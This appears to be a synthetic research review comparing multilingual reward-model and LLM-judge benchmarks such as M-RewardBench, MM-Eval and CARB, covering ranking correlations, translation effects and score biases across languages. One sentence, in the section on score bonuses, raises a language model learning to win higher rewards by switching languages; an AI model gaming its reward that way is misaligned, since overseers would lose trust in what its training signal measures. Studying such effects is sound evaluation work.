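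M-RewardBench doesn't predict the ranking on IndoPref any better than the English original does. This is more surprising, because M-RewardBench contains 2,869 Indonesian items and the English benchmark contains none. The difference between 0.77 for the English benchmark and 0.72 for M-RewardBench is too small to show that translation made the prediction worse, but there is no sign in these results that translating the items into 23 languages improved it.

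The five core subsets of MM-Eval, which these scores come from, have no Indonesian items, yet their ranking agrees best with IndoPref's. This may not be due to MM-Eval's more careful construction, because most of its advantage comes from four judges in two families. These two Nemotron models and two RM-R1 models rank much lower on both MM-Eval and IndoPref than on M-RewardBench. Among the other 13 strong judges, the correlation with IndoPref is 0.78 for M-RewardBench and 0.73 for MM-Eval, and the rankings from M-RewardBench and MM-Eval are almost identical (correlation 0.95).

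The four judges fall behind in different categories on the two benchmarks. They have the lowest Safety scores on MM-Eval among the 15 strongest judges in the breakdown, and they score between 47% and 54% in mathematics on IndoPref, compared with 61% to 83% for the other eleven.

The four judges' low mathematics scores on IndoPref are puzzling, because all four score over 93% on M-RewardBench's Reasoning items. Many of IndoPref's mathematics pairs may contain two correct solutions, in which case the label depends on which explanation the annotators liked better. Difficulty following Indonesian is probably not the cause, since the judges so reliably recognize wrong solutions in translated items.

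The best-controlled comparison is between IndoPref and the Indonesian part of M-RewardBench, because the language and the judges are the same. For the 19 judges with detailed scores, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks is about 0.6. Leaving out IndoPref's mathematics category raises it to about 0.8.

One of the ten categories therefore accounts for much of the disagreement, and translation is not the only possible explanation for the rest. Half of M-RewardBench is mathematics and code, and its labels mostly reflect correctness, while IndoPref's labels reflect what people preferred across ten kinds of request.

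Some rank changes may reflect failures to follow the answer format rather than differences in judging ability. M-Prometheus-14B scores 79.5% on M-RewardBench but only 48.2% on IndoPref, where a smaller M-Prometheus model scores 60.1%. It also scores 12.5% on INCLUDE, a test with four answer options, where guessing would give 25%. A score that low suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected format. If this also happened on IndoPref, its fall from 18th to last place doesn't measure its understanding of Indonesian.

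### How much of the change is chance?

Rankings of the same evaluators can differ between small test sets by chance alone. MM-Eval's Chat subset has about 63 items per language, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. On M-RewardBench, the margin for a single language is about 1.5 points.

The third column of the next table shows how often an evaluator that is truly 4 points worse than another will still get the higher score, if the two evaluators' mistakes are unrelated.

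The last column concerns a whole group of evaluators whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly the spread among the 17 strong judges on IndoPref. It shows the correlation one should expect between their scores on the test and their true accuracies. If V is the variance of the true accuracies and E is the variance due to chance, this is

expected correlation ≈ √(V / (V + E)).

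With 444 items and an accuracy of 70%, E is 0.7 × 0.3 / 444, or 4.7 squared percentage points. V is 4, so the expected correlation is √(4 / (4 + 4.7)), or 0.68.

| Items and typical accuracy | Margin of error | Worse evaluator comes out ahead | Expected correlation with true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 items, 70% | 11 points | 31% of the time | 0.33 |
| 444 items, 70% | 4.3 points | 10% of the time | 0.68 |
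| 2,869 items, 80% | 1.5 points | Almost never | 0.94 |

If a researcher tested strong evaluators on 63 native items and found a correlation of 0.3 with their ranking on a translated test, this would not be evidence that native writing had changed the ranking. We would expect a correlation of about 0.3 even if the true ranking were the same on both tests.

These calculations are a little too pessimistic because evaluators tend to fail on the same items, so an unusually hard sample lowers all their scores without changing their order. Only the items on which two evaluators disagree affect which one ranks higher. If the two in the example disagree on 20% of the items, the worse one scores higher on a 63-item sample about 24% of the time rather than 31%.

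Counting items can make a benchmark look more precise than it is, both for translated sets and for native ones whose pairs share prompts. M-RewardBench has over 65,000 translated items, but they are versions of the same 2,869. An evaluator that happens to suit those items will benefit in every language, and averaging over 23 languages won't remove that advantage.

The small number of evaluators is another limitation. With 23 judges, a correlation of 0.72 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.9. Most differences between rows in the table of benchmark comparisons are smaller than this uncertainty. A better study would need more native items and more evaluators from a wider range of families.

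### What happens with ordinary language models

There is more evidence on language models that answer questions than on evaluators that compare answers. The benchmark *MultiLoKo* (2025) has 500 questions for each of 31 languages, collected separately in each language and on locally relevant topics. It tests 11 language models on these questions and on questions translated from English.

A model's score on the local questions can differ from its score on the translated ones by up to 22 points in some languages, far more than chance would produce with 500 questions. A gap that large could easily change which language a model seems to be worst at, so translated questions are a poor guide to how well a model answers questions about a particular country.

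A large difference in scores doesn't have to change the ranking of models, since they might all lose about the same amount. *MultiLoKo* reports a correlation of 0.97 between model rankings on machine and human translations of the same material. This supports the earlier finding that the choice of translator rarely changes the order of models, but it doesn't show whether native questions change it. The scores were again less stable than the ranking. Machine translation lowered the models' average scores by 2% to 34% relative to their scores with human translation, and changed the estimated difficulty of some languages by up to 12 points.

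Thellmann and colleagues compare rankings directly in *Gold vs. Translation*. They tested 29 language models on DeepL translations of MMLU and on six native sources in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian. One source covers two of the languages, so there are seven comparisons, each within a single language.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two tests agree on the order of each pair of models. If they put 90% of the pairs in the same order and 10% in the opposite order, tau is 0.8. Tau was highest, at 0.89, where the native test covers school or university subjects that MMLU also covers, so about 94% of the pairs kept their order. It was lowest, at 0.51, for SwedishFacts, which tests knowledge of Swedish people and events, and about a quarter of the pairs changed order.

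The 29 models range from under 2 billion parameters to over 70 billion, and large models beat small ones on almost any test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore tested whether the translated score helps predict the native score after accounting for a model's size and its general ability in the language. They measured that ability with the reading test Belebele.

For Skolprov, a set of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing questions, the translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation in native scores (confidence interval 3.8% to 25.3%). Across all seven comparisons, the translated score made a robust contribution in four, a marginal contribution in two, and no significant contribution in one, SwedishFacts.

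The obvious explanation for why SwedishFacts agrees least is its subject matter, since 97.8% of its questions depend on knowledge of a particular culture or region, compared with 14.3% in Skolprov. But SwedishFacts is also the only native test without answer options, and Thellmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects. Chance in small samples doesn't explain the result, because SwedishFacts has 1,292 questions and Skolprov only 545. However, half of the models have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and some of these may answer so few SwedishFacts questions correctly that their order is mostly luck.

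Other research also suggests that native and translated tests rank models differently. Thellmann and colleagues cite a review by Wu and colleagues (2025) of more than 2,000 multilingual benchmarks, which found that scores on localized benchmarks correlate more strongly with human preferences than scores on translated ones. The correlations could differ only if the two kinds of benchmark give different results for some models. This doesn't show that translation causes the difference unless the benchmarks test the same skills.

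The Nordic and Baltic results come closest to isolating the effect of subject matter, because the languages and models stay the same while the subject varies. They suggest that a translated test can predict how models rank on native questions about medicine or mathematics, but predicts poorly how they rank on questions about local life. If evaluators behave the same way, M-RewardBench should be most reliable for choosing a judge of Indonesian mathematics solutions with clear right and wrong answers, and least reliable for choosing one that must spot errors about Indonesian history.

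## Do benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is in other languages?

The direct way to find the best reward model for Vietnamese is to use every candidate for its intended task and compare the results. Developers use benchmarks because this experiment is more expensive. If a benchmark ranks the candidates in roughly the same order as the experiment does, other developers can rely on the benchmark instead.

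Son and colleagues tested MM-Eval this way, and Zhang and colleagues did the same for their benchmark, CARB. Both teams included M-RewardBench for comparison and found that it predicted the results poorly. But the CARB study contains inconsistencies that make M-RewardBench look worse than it probably is.

### Choosing answers and training models

In a best-of-N test, each reward model picks one of, say, 16 answers to each question, and the researchers grade its choices. This takes fairly few resources because all the reward models can score the same answers.

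In a training test, researchers use each reward model to train a separate copy of the same language model, then grade the copies' outputs. This takes much more compute, since 17 reward models require 17 training runs.

Benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to how useful a reward model is. Suppose a language model solves a hard problem in only one of 32 attempts, and a reward model prefers the right answer to any given wrong one 90% of the time. If these comparisons were independent, the reward model would pick the right answer from the 32 only 4% of the time (0.9³¹), or 20% of the time if its accuracy were 95%. Real comparisons aren't independent, but a few wrong answers that a reward model badly overrates can still matter more than its average accuracy.

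Razin and colleagues, cited by Malik and colleagues, found that the result of training with a reward model also depends on the spread of its scores, which accuracy does not measure.

### MM-Eval and competition mathematics

Son and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, write 32 answers to each question in MCLM-IMO, a multilingual set of competition mathematics problems. Five reward models with 7 to 13 billion parameters then chose among the answers. The researchers left out larger reward models because differences in size could have hidden the pattern they were looking for.

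MM-Eval scores predicted the results well (R² = 0.848, p = 0.0265, a correlation of 0.92). The correlations for RewardBench and M-RewardBench were negligible. Son and colleagues conclude that high scores on English or translated benchmarks don't reliably show that a reward model can pick correct solutions in multilingual mathematics.

Five reward models are very few for such a conclusion. The true correlation for MM-Eval could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99. The other two benchmarks had measured correlations of roughly zero, but their true correlations could be as high as about 0.88. The study therefore shows that MM-Eval has some predictive value here, but not that it predicts better than M-RewardBench.

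The test also resembles MM-Eval's Reasoning items. These are mathematics problems too, and their solutions come from Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family as the one that wrote the 32 answers. A reward model that is good at spotting Qwen's mistakes should do well on both.

This may not be the whole explanation, because Reasoning counts for only a fifth of the total MM-Eval score. The five reward models are probably the five classifiers in MM-Eval's main results, which are all in this size range. Of these, FsfairX has the best Reasoning score but is only third overall, because it did so badly on Safety. If the correlation uses overall scores, a preference for refusals helped predict success in mathematics, which is hard to explain except by chance.

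### CARB and the choice among 16 answers

Zhang and colleagues tested more reward models on more tasks. Four language models (7 to 9 billion parameters) each wrote 16 answers per question, and 20 reward models chose among them. The questions came from INCLUDE (the collection of local exams), BLEnD (questions about everyday life in different cultures) and OMGEval (open-ended questions). Pairing each language model with each test gave 12 comparisons.

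The rank correlation between CARB scores and results ranged from 0.34 to 0.83 and averaged 0.66. For M-RewardBench, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.41 and averaged 0.27.

However, the paper's two sets of correlations use different results for how well the reward models chose answers. These results should match, because how well a model chose answers can't depend on which benchmark it is compared with. For Gemma 2 9B's answers to BLEnD, for example, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B comes seventh in the list used for CARB and last in the list used for M-RewardBench.

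The next table shows how much this matters. The first row gives the averages of the published correlations, and the other rows are recalculated from the published ranks.

| Results used | CARB | M-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| A different list for each benchmark, as published | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| CARB's list for both | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| M-RewardBench's list for both | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| CARB's list for both, without two doubtful reward models | 0.67 | 0.65 |

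CARB's list is more believable because three old, weak reward models are near the bottom in most of its comparisons. In the other list, the reward model that leads both benchmarks comes last in one comparison. But even with CARB's list, M-RewardBench does much better than in the published figures.

The last row leaves out two reward models whose M-RewardBench ranks look wrong. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B ranks 16th of 20, but the same paper reports that it scored 90.4% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of M-RewardBench, slightly above the top-ranked reward model's score. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranks last, behind a model with 1.4 billion parameters, but Malik and colleagues measured it at 72.5% on RewardBench 2, far above chance.

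Dropping inconvenient cases after seeing the results is risky, but there are independent reasons to doubt both ranks. Without those ranks, the two benchmarks predict the best-of-16 results about equally well, so the test is not good evidence that M-RewardBench is worse than CARB, even on cultural questions.

### CARB and training

The training test is better evidence for CARB. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimization) to train Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 5,000 prompts each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. For each prompt, the language model writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and GRPO makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. GPT-4o then rated the trained models' answers to BLEnD and OMGEval from 1 to 10.

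Across 17 reward models, CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in these ratings (r² above 0.6, p below 0.001). M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The table shows five of the 17 models.

| Reward model | M-RewardBench | CARB | BLEnD rating | OMGEval rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.7% | 70.3% | 4.81 | 6.87 |
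| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 88.5% | 56.7% | 4.05 | 4.07 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.8% | 67.4% | 5.12 | 7.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 79.8% | 61.8% | 4.98 | 7.04 |
| RM-Gemma-7B | 69.9% | 45.3% | 3.02 | 4.03 |

The choice of reward model matters, since OMGEval ratings range from about 4 to 8. M-RewardBench badly misranks one of the 17 reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B. It places this model fourth, but training with it gave the second-lowest OMGEval rating. CARB ranks it 14th. The reward model that produced the best results ranks second on CARB but only eighth on M-RewardBench.

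The figures for M-RewardBench are again too low. One of the 17 reward models scores 31.0% on it, far below chance, but 65.7% on CARB. The low score probably comes from an error in running the test. Without this model, the share of variation that M-RewardBench explains rises from 2% to 35% for BLEnD ratings and from 4% to 23% for OMGEval ratings. CARB still explains 67% and 66%, respectively.

Much of M-RewardBench's remaining predictive power comes from two weak reward models. With those two also excluded, M-RewardBench explains only 19% of the variation in BLEnD ratings, while CARB explains 63%. So CARB's advantage in training is smaller than the published figures suggest, but it doesn't depend on a few outliers.

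Both benchmarks rank Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B first, so a developer who picks the top scorer would choose the same model with either one. That model gave the third-best BLEnD rating and the fourth-best OMGEval rating.

A developer relying on either benchmark would not have chosen Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2, yet the language model trained with it came second on both tests. This fits the finding by Malik and colleagues that training works better when the reward model and the language model are closely related, since both models here are based on Llama 3.1 8B. But a reward model built directly on the Tülu model ranked only in the middle, so a close relationship isn't enough.

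### Benchmarks tested by their own creators

In both studies, the team chose the tasks for testing its own benchmark and compared it with M-RewardBench. MM-Eval, which has many mathematics items, predicted usefulness well on mathematics, and CARB predicted it well on questions about culture. CARB and some of the training prompts also draw on the same source, MANGO. Neither team tested M-RewardBench on tasks closer to its own content, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests.

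Another concern is that GPT-4o wrote or translated many of CARB's prompts and then graded the BLEnD and OMGEval answers, so its biases could have influenced both the benchmark and the results. But Zhang and colleagues compared its ratings with those of native annotators and found a correlation of 0.93. In the best-of-16 test, CARB's average correlation with the INCLUDE results is 0.70, slightly higher than its average across all three tests. GPT-4o's grading can't explain that result because INCLUDE has fixed right answers. However, the training ratings that Zhang and colleagues list don't cover INCLUDE.

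Benchmark creators often find that their own benchmark predicts usefulness best, but this can be weak evidence. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), an English benchmark for reward models that adapt to individual users, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with training results, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two other benchmarks. All of these values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, in which case even 0.37 can't be distinguished from zero.

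### Is translation to blame?

Neither study compares translated items with natively written versions of the same items, so M-RewardBench's weak results could come from the English benchmark it translates rather than from the translation. Several findings suggest that they do.

In the mathematics test, the untranslated RewardBench predicted results no better than M-RewardBench. This is only weak evidence that translation errors aren't to blame, because the two benchmarks may fail for different reasons. RewardBench may fail because it doesn't test other languages, and M-RewardBench because its translations are bad. The two also rank reward models so similarly that one could hardly have predicted results well if the other didn't.

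Evidence from English alone is more informative because it doesn't involve translation. Gureja and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues, which found that a better RewardBench score does not necessarily lead to better results in training with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method for RLHF.

Malik and colleagues found something similar with RewardBench 2. They trained the same Tülu model separately with each of 17 reward models. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8% to 68.5% all raised it to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. Researchers could use the benchmark to identify bad reward models but not to rank the decent ones. Some of the top-scoring reward models gave much worse results when used in training because they came from a different model family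 or had learned from different prompts.

The same benchmark predicted best-of-16 results very well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models and seven English tests. Malik and colleagues report that other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well and training results poorly. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models with higher scores on its English items choose better answers in code and mathematics.

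This complicates the case against RewardBench. Its weakness in training has a clear parallel in English. Its failure in the best-of-32 mathematics test has no clear parallel there, and may be due to chance, the difficulty of competition problems, or a real loss of predictive value outside English.

A benchmark can predict training results fairly well. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) presents PPE, an English benchmark designed to predict the results of training, as judged by real human preferences, and reports a correlation of 0.77 between its scores and those results. Even without translation, the choice of items and measures can greatly affect how well a benchmark predicts training results.

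Translating RewardBench would also preserve some of its flaws, such as the different layouts of right and wrong solutions in its mathematics items. Malik and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned their reward models to RewardBench. Scores on the old and new versions of the benchmark agree less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones Malik and colleagues trained.

Subject matter may also explain M-RewardBench's weak results. The benchmark contains so much mathematics and code that even a perfect native version might predict poorly which reward model will improve answers about Mexican food. The difference in subject matter could explain much of CARB's advantage in training, even if the translations are sound.

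### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could also tell these explanations apart by comparing scores on the translated and rewritten Indonesian items, proposed earlier for comparing rankings, with results in use. They would also need a translation of an English benchmark that predicts English results well. A language model would answer prompts from Indonesian users, with about the same mix of tasks as the benchmarks. Each reward model would choose among the answers, and Indonesian speakers would grade the chosen answers without knowing which reward model had picked them.

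| Scores and results compared | If translation is the problem | If RewardBench is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| English RewardBench, English results | Good prediction | Poor prediction |
| Translated RewardBench, Indonesian results | Poor prediction | Poor prediction |
| Rewritten RewardBench, Indonesian results | Good prediction | Poor prediction |
| Translation of a better benchmark, Indonesian results | Poor prediction | Good prediction |

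Both explanations could be partly true, and the correlations would then fall in between. Researchers could start with the first two rows, which require no new preference items. If RewardBench predicts English results no better than its translation predicts Indonesian ones, translation probably isn't the main problem.

The experiment would need far more than five reward models. Detecting a difference between correlations of 0.4 and 0.6 takes about 110 reward models if the correlations come from separate groups of models, and probably fewer if the same models are scored on both tests. This is feasible for best-of-N, since the English test used 113.

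Grading would also be manageable, because each answer needs grading only once, however many reward models choose it. With 500 prompts and 16 answers to each, there are at most 8,000 answers, and grading them all would take roughly 330 hours at the pace of KUDGE's annotators. Training 110 language models would require far more resources, so a training test would probably have to use fewer reward models and could detect only large differences between the benchmarks.

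## What can be learned only from the same items in many languages?

Suppose an evaluator gives the same answers an average of 3.7 out of 5 in Hindi and 3.2 in Italian. It may be grading Hindi more generously. Natively written items can show how well an evaluator judges Hindi, but testing whether it treats the same content alike in both languages requires parallel items.

This matters when developers compare scores across languages. A safety filter, for example, may block every answer below a fixed score, whatever its language. Pairwise accuracy can't detect a shift in one language's scores, since an evaluator that adds two points to every Hindi answer still ranks those answers in the same order.

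Such a bonus often cancels out in GRPO training too, because GRPO usually compares answers in the same language. But Zhou and colleagues point out that a language model might learn to get higher rewards by switching languages.

### The Language Consistency Index

Son and colleagues advise against machine-translating whole preference datasets, but they use translated items to study consistency. The Language Consistency subset of their MM-Eval benchmark has 50 items in each of 122 languages, taken from Belebele, a human-translated reading comprehension test.

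Each prompt asks for a multiple-choice reading test in a particular language. The chosen answer is a real Belebele item, with a passage, a question, four options and the solution. The rejected answer combines parts of different items. In one example, a passage about courier companies comes with a question about who began a period of colonization, and the listed solution is "Photographing wildflowers". Son and colleagues mixed the parts in the same way in every language to keep the items parallel. They also made the task easy so that score differences would reflect the language more than the difficulty.

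The evaluator scores each answer separately. For each language i, ΔSᵢ is the average score of the chosen answers minus the average score of the rejected ones. The Language Consistency Index (LCI) is the mean of these gaps, each divided by the largest gap in any language:

LCI = (1/N) Σ ΔSᵢ / ΔS_max

N is the number of languages. If the gap is 3.0 points in English, 2.4 in Turkish and 1.5 in Swahili, the ratios are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and the index is 0.77. An evaluator with the same gap in every language scores 1.

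A high index doesn't always mean that an evaluator is good or fair, as these invented cases show.

| Evaluator | Gap in English | Gap in Turkish | Gap in Swahili | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates good from bad answers less well in some languages | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.77 |
| Barely separates good from bad answers in any language | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Adds a point to both answers in Swahili | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 |

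The second evaluator is nearly useless, but it gets a perfect index because its score gaps are uniformly tiny across languages. The third gives Swahili answers higher scores, but the index does not detect this because both answers' scores rise by the same amount.

Chance also lowers the index a little because its divisor is the largest of 122 uncertain averages. If the true gap is 3 points in every language, but individual items vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 point, a perfectly fair evaluator would score only about 0.9.

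In the 2024 tests, the proprietary judges scored close to or above 0.8, while open judges and reward models mostly scored no higher than 0.6. Chance can't easily explain a result that low. Son and colleagues found that the gap between the scores of good and bad answers narrows in lower-resource languages, where good answers lose points and bad answers gain them.

The written feedback of one judge, Prometheus2-8x7B, suggests why. The judge gave a good item about the origins of walking 5 points in English but 1 in Malayalam, where its feedback described an unrelated question about the battery life of a device. The incoherent item about courier companies got 1 point in English but 5 in Amharic, where the feedback praised an unrelated passage about library services. An evaluator that can't read an answer has little basis for giving it a very high or very low score, so its averages for good and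 bad answers will move closer together.

### Higher scores for bad answers in Hindi

Zhou and colleagues studied scores in M-RewardBench's languages and in English. They used only the rejected answers, because scores for these are more spread out. Each evaluator scored 100 answers from each of the four categories in each of 23 languages.

The four judges gave the same answers an average of 3.71 out of 5 in Hindi and 3.20 in Italian. Zhou and colleagues put the scores of the four reward models on a common scale, on which Greek scored highest and English lowest. The reward models' scores tended to be higher in languages that make up a smaller share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages (Spearman correlation −0.81). Exceptions include Indonesian, which M-RewardBench classes as mid-resource but which has some of the lowest reward model scores.

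Zhou and colleagues tested two more judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, on two of the categories. The pattern was the same, with Hindi and Hebrew among the languages scored most generously. The difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring languages ranged from 0.55 to 1.28 points.

To see how this would affect a filter, Zhou and colleagues used the median score for each evaluator and category as a single threshold for all languages. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates across languages for the reward models. For the last column, they first shifted each language's scores so that its average matched the overall average.

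| Category | Difference in acceptance | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 points | 13.5 points |
| Chat-Hard | 43.0 points | 13.0 points |
| Reasoning | 20.1 points | 7.5 points |
| Safety | 36.9 points | 12.2 points |

The paper gives 43 points as the maximum, but its table appears to average over the four reward models, and a single model can show a larger difference. On Safety, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 accepted 23% of the rejected answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian, a difference of 44 points. Its pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have little reason to worry.

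The earlier question about why free speech leads to hate speech is one of these items. The rejected answer accepts the question's false premise, and the filter blocks that answer in English but not in Ukrainian.

Adjusting the scores for each language reduces the average difference from 33.4 to 11.6 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to scores being more spread out in some languages than in others, and to items whose scores depend on the language. But much of it may be chance. With 100 answers per language, even a fair evaluator's acceptance rates would normally differ by roughly 10 points between the highest and lowest of 23 languages.

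Zhou and colleagues suspect that evaluators give higher scores when they are less certain. As one measure of uncertainty, they calculated how improbable each answer was under the reward model's underlying language model. By this measure, Hebrew answers were 2.6 times as surprising as English ones, and languages with more surprising answers tended to get higher scores. But this can't be the whole explanation, because within a single language, three of the four reward models tended to give more surprising answers lower scores in the two chat categories. An answer's language also helped predict its score even after they accounted for surprise.

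### Do good answers gain too?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that evaluators are more generous in lower-resource languages, but they scored only rejected answers. Their result is consistent with MM-Eval, in which Son and colleagues also found that bad answers gain points in those languages. Son and colleagues tested good answers too, and found that those lose points.

In this invented example, a bad answer gains half a point in Hindi for two different reasons, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to correct the scores.

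| | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Hindi, if the evaluator is generous to every answer | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Hindi, if the evaluator separates answers less well | 4.0 | 2.0 |

If the evaluator scores every answer 0.5 higher in Hindi than in English, subtracting 0.5 from all Hindi scores makes them match the English ones. If it instead separates good and bad answers less well in Hindi, the same correction fixes the bad answer's score but lowers the good answer's to 3.5, a full point below its English score. A developer should therefore not base such a correction on rejected answers alone.

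Zhou and colleagues' accuracy figures fit the second explanation better. On Chat, the Skywork model's accuracy drops from 99% in English to 83% in Hindi and 74% in Hebrew. Another reward model, URM Llama 3.1 8B, drops from 97% in English to 56% in Hebrew, although Zhou and colleagues describe accuracy as uniformly high. An equal bonus for both answers couldn't cause these drops. Either the models separate good and bad answers less well in these languages, or translation has damaged some of the pairs. Part of the problem is therefore visible in pairwise accuracy.

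### Is the evaluator or the translation responsible?

Gureja and colleagues translated M-RewardBench with Google Translate, so differences in translation quality may contribute to the differences in scores between languages. Zhou and colleagues treat the items as identical in content across languages, partly because they mistakenly believe that professionals translated them.

A translation could raise the score of a bad answer by removing the mistake that made it bad, or by making harmful instructions too vague to be useful. If Google Translate does this more often in lower-resource languages, the evaluators would seem more generous in those languages. But poor translation could also lower scores by making an answer harder to read, so the direction of the effect isn't obvious. English is the only language in the comparison with original text, so a preference for translationese could help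 explain its low scores.

Machine translation is unlikely to be the only cause, because bad answers also gained in MM-Eval's consistency subset, which uses human translations. But that subset covers many languages with far less training data than any in M-RewardBench, so it doesn't show how much of the effect in Hindi or Hebrew is due to the evaluators.

Zhou and colleagues also point out that evaluators largely agree on which languages get the highest and lowest scores. They see this agreement as evidence of a shared bias. However, if the Hindi translations made bad answers look better, many evaluators would also give Hindi higher scores.

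Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, show why parallel scores alone can't fully separate judges' language preferences from the effects of translation. Suppose judge A gives the same answers 3.2 in English and 3.8 in Hindi, while judge B gives them 3.0 and 3.2. Scores rise by 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, an average of 0.4. The difference shows that A favours Hindi more than B does, but determining whether the average rise comes from the judges or the translations requires other evidence, such as human ratings of the same texts.

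Some differences are specific to one judge and therefore easier to interpret. Mahmood and colleagues had five judges score 1,500 M-RewardBench items in each of seven languages, and the ranking of the judges by score varied considerably between languages. The average Kendall's tau between two languages was 0.43, so about 28% of judge pairs changed order. In a separate test of reward models, Zhang and colleagues found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored most consistently across languages when the prompts were in Chinese, while two other models showed a bias towards English. They suspect this reflects the languages in each model's training data.

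The language of the grading instructions is another possible cause. Zhou and colleagues translated the judges' instructions into the language of each item. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) tested four judges in 27 languages and found that instructions in the item's language had opposite effects on different judges, even when the content was the same. Zhou and colleagues also tested reward models, which received no grading instructions, so the reward models' results are better evidence than the judges' results.

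Researchers could start to measure the effect of translation with existing material. Gureja and colleagues also translated M-RewardBench with NLLB, so researchers could score the rejected answers in both versions. If Hindi's advantage over Italian changed with the translator, translation would have to be part of the cause. If it didn't change, both translation systems might still share the same flaws, and the next step would be to have native speakers rewrite a sample of the answers.

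### How often does translation change a verdict?

Parallel items can also show whether an evaluator chooses the same answer in two languages. The kappa comparison with English choices does this for M-RewardBench. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* counts the verdicts that change, using a procedure called Judge-LS. GPT-4.1 mini translated all 419 items of LLMBar, the main source of RewardBench's Chat-Hard category, into Chinese, with instructions to preserve every error. Four judges then compared the answers in each pair in English and in Chinese, with the answers shown in both orders.

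| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Verdicts that changed in Chinese | Verdicts that changed when the English answers swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 11.1% | 9.3% |

(The accuracy figures count a tie as half right.)

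Translating an item into Chinese changes about as many verdicts as showing the same two English answers in the opposite order (last column). So although one verdict in seven or nine changes, many of these changes may come from judges that are unsure about a pair in any language.

But the changes are lopsided, so chance alone doesn't explain the results. For GPT-4.1 Mini, about 10% of verdicts went from right to wrong and only 4% from wrong to right. All four judges lost accuracy in Chinese, and the differences were statistically significant.

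Some of the changed verdicts may be correct, because a translation can change which answer is better, and no bilingual reader systematically checked the translations. An automatic check flagged 19 items, mostly for large changes in length or in the numbers they contain. Without these items, the judges still changed 9.8% to 13.8% of their verdicts. But this check can't detect a translation that repairs a mistake in the rejected answer, and the correct verdict on an LLMBar item often depends on a small detail. A bilingual reader could start with the items on which all four judges changed their verdict in the same direction, because a shared change is more likely to come from the translation.

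Newer judges can be much more consistent, at least on exam questions. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) tested judges on 311 questions from Global-MMLU Lite in 23 languages. Judges saw each question once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and each time decided whether the answer was correct. GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time, compared with 93.4% for Jev and 85.7% for Qwen3.8-27B. Jev is a cheaper model that returns probabilities for the possible verdicts instead of writing text.

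Jev and Qwen also made different kinds of new errors. In low-resource languages, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts went from right to wrong and only 1.4% from wrong to right. In most of the new errors, Jev accepted a wrong answer that it had rejected in English. Qwen's new errors were mainly rejections of right answers that it had accepted in English. MM-Eval's finding that bad answers gain points and good answers lose them may therefore combine two problems that don't always occur in the same judge.

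The results also look far better than those of an earlier study, *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025), which tested judges in 25 languages and found an average Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two raters, of about 0.3. GPT-6.1 reached 0.95. Part of this difference probably comes from test design. Liu and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, whereas Fu and Liu used only correct reference answers, so a good judge would approve almost everything, which alone can make kappa low.

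As with GPT-4 Turbo on M-RewardBench, GPT-6.1's consistency suggests that bad translations are not the main problem. Most of Qwen's disagreement with its own English verdicts must therefore have another cause, although the comparison isn't quite fair, since GPT-6.1 could reason before answering and Qwen couldn't. A language's resource level doesn't fully predict how often a model will agree with its English verdicts. Jev matched its own 96.8% of the time in Albanian but only 77.5% in Yoruba, even though Global-MMLU Lite classes both as low-resource.
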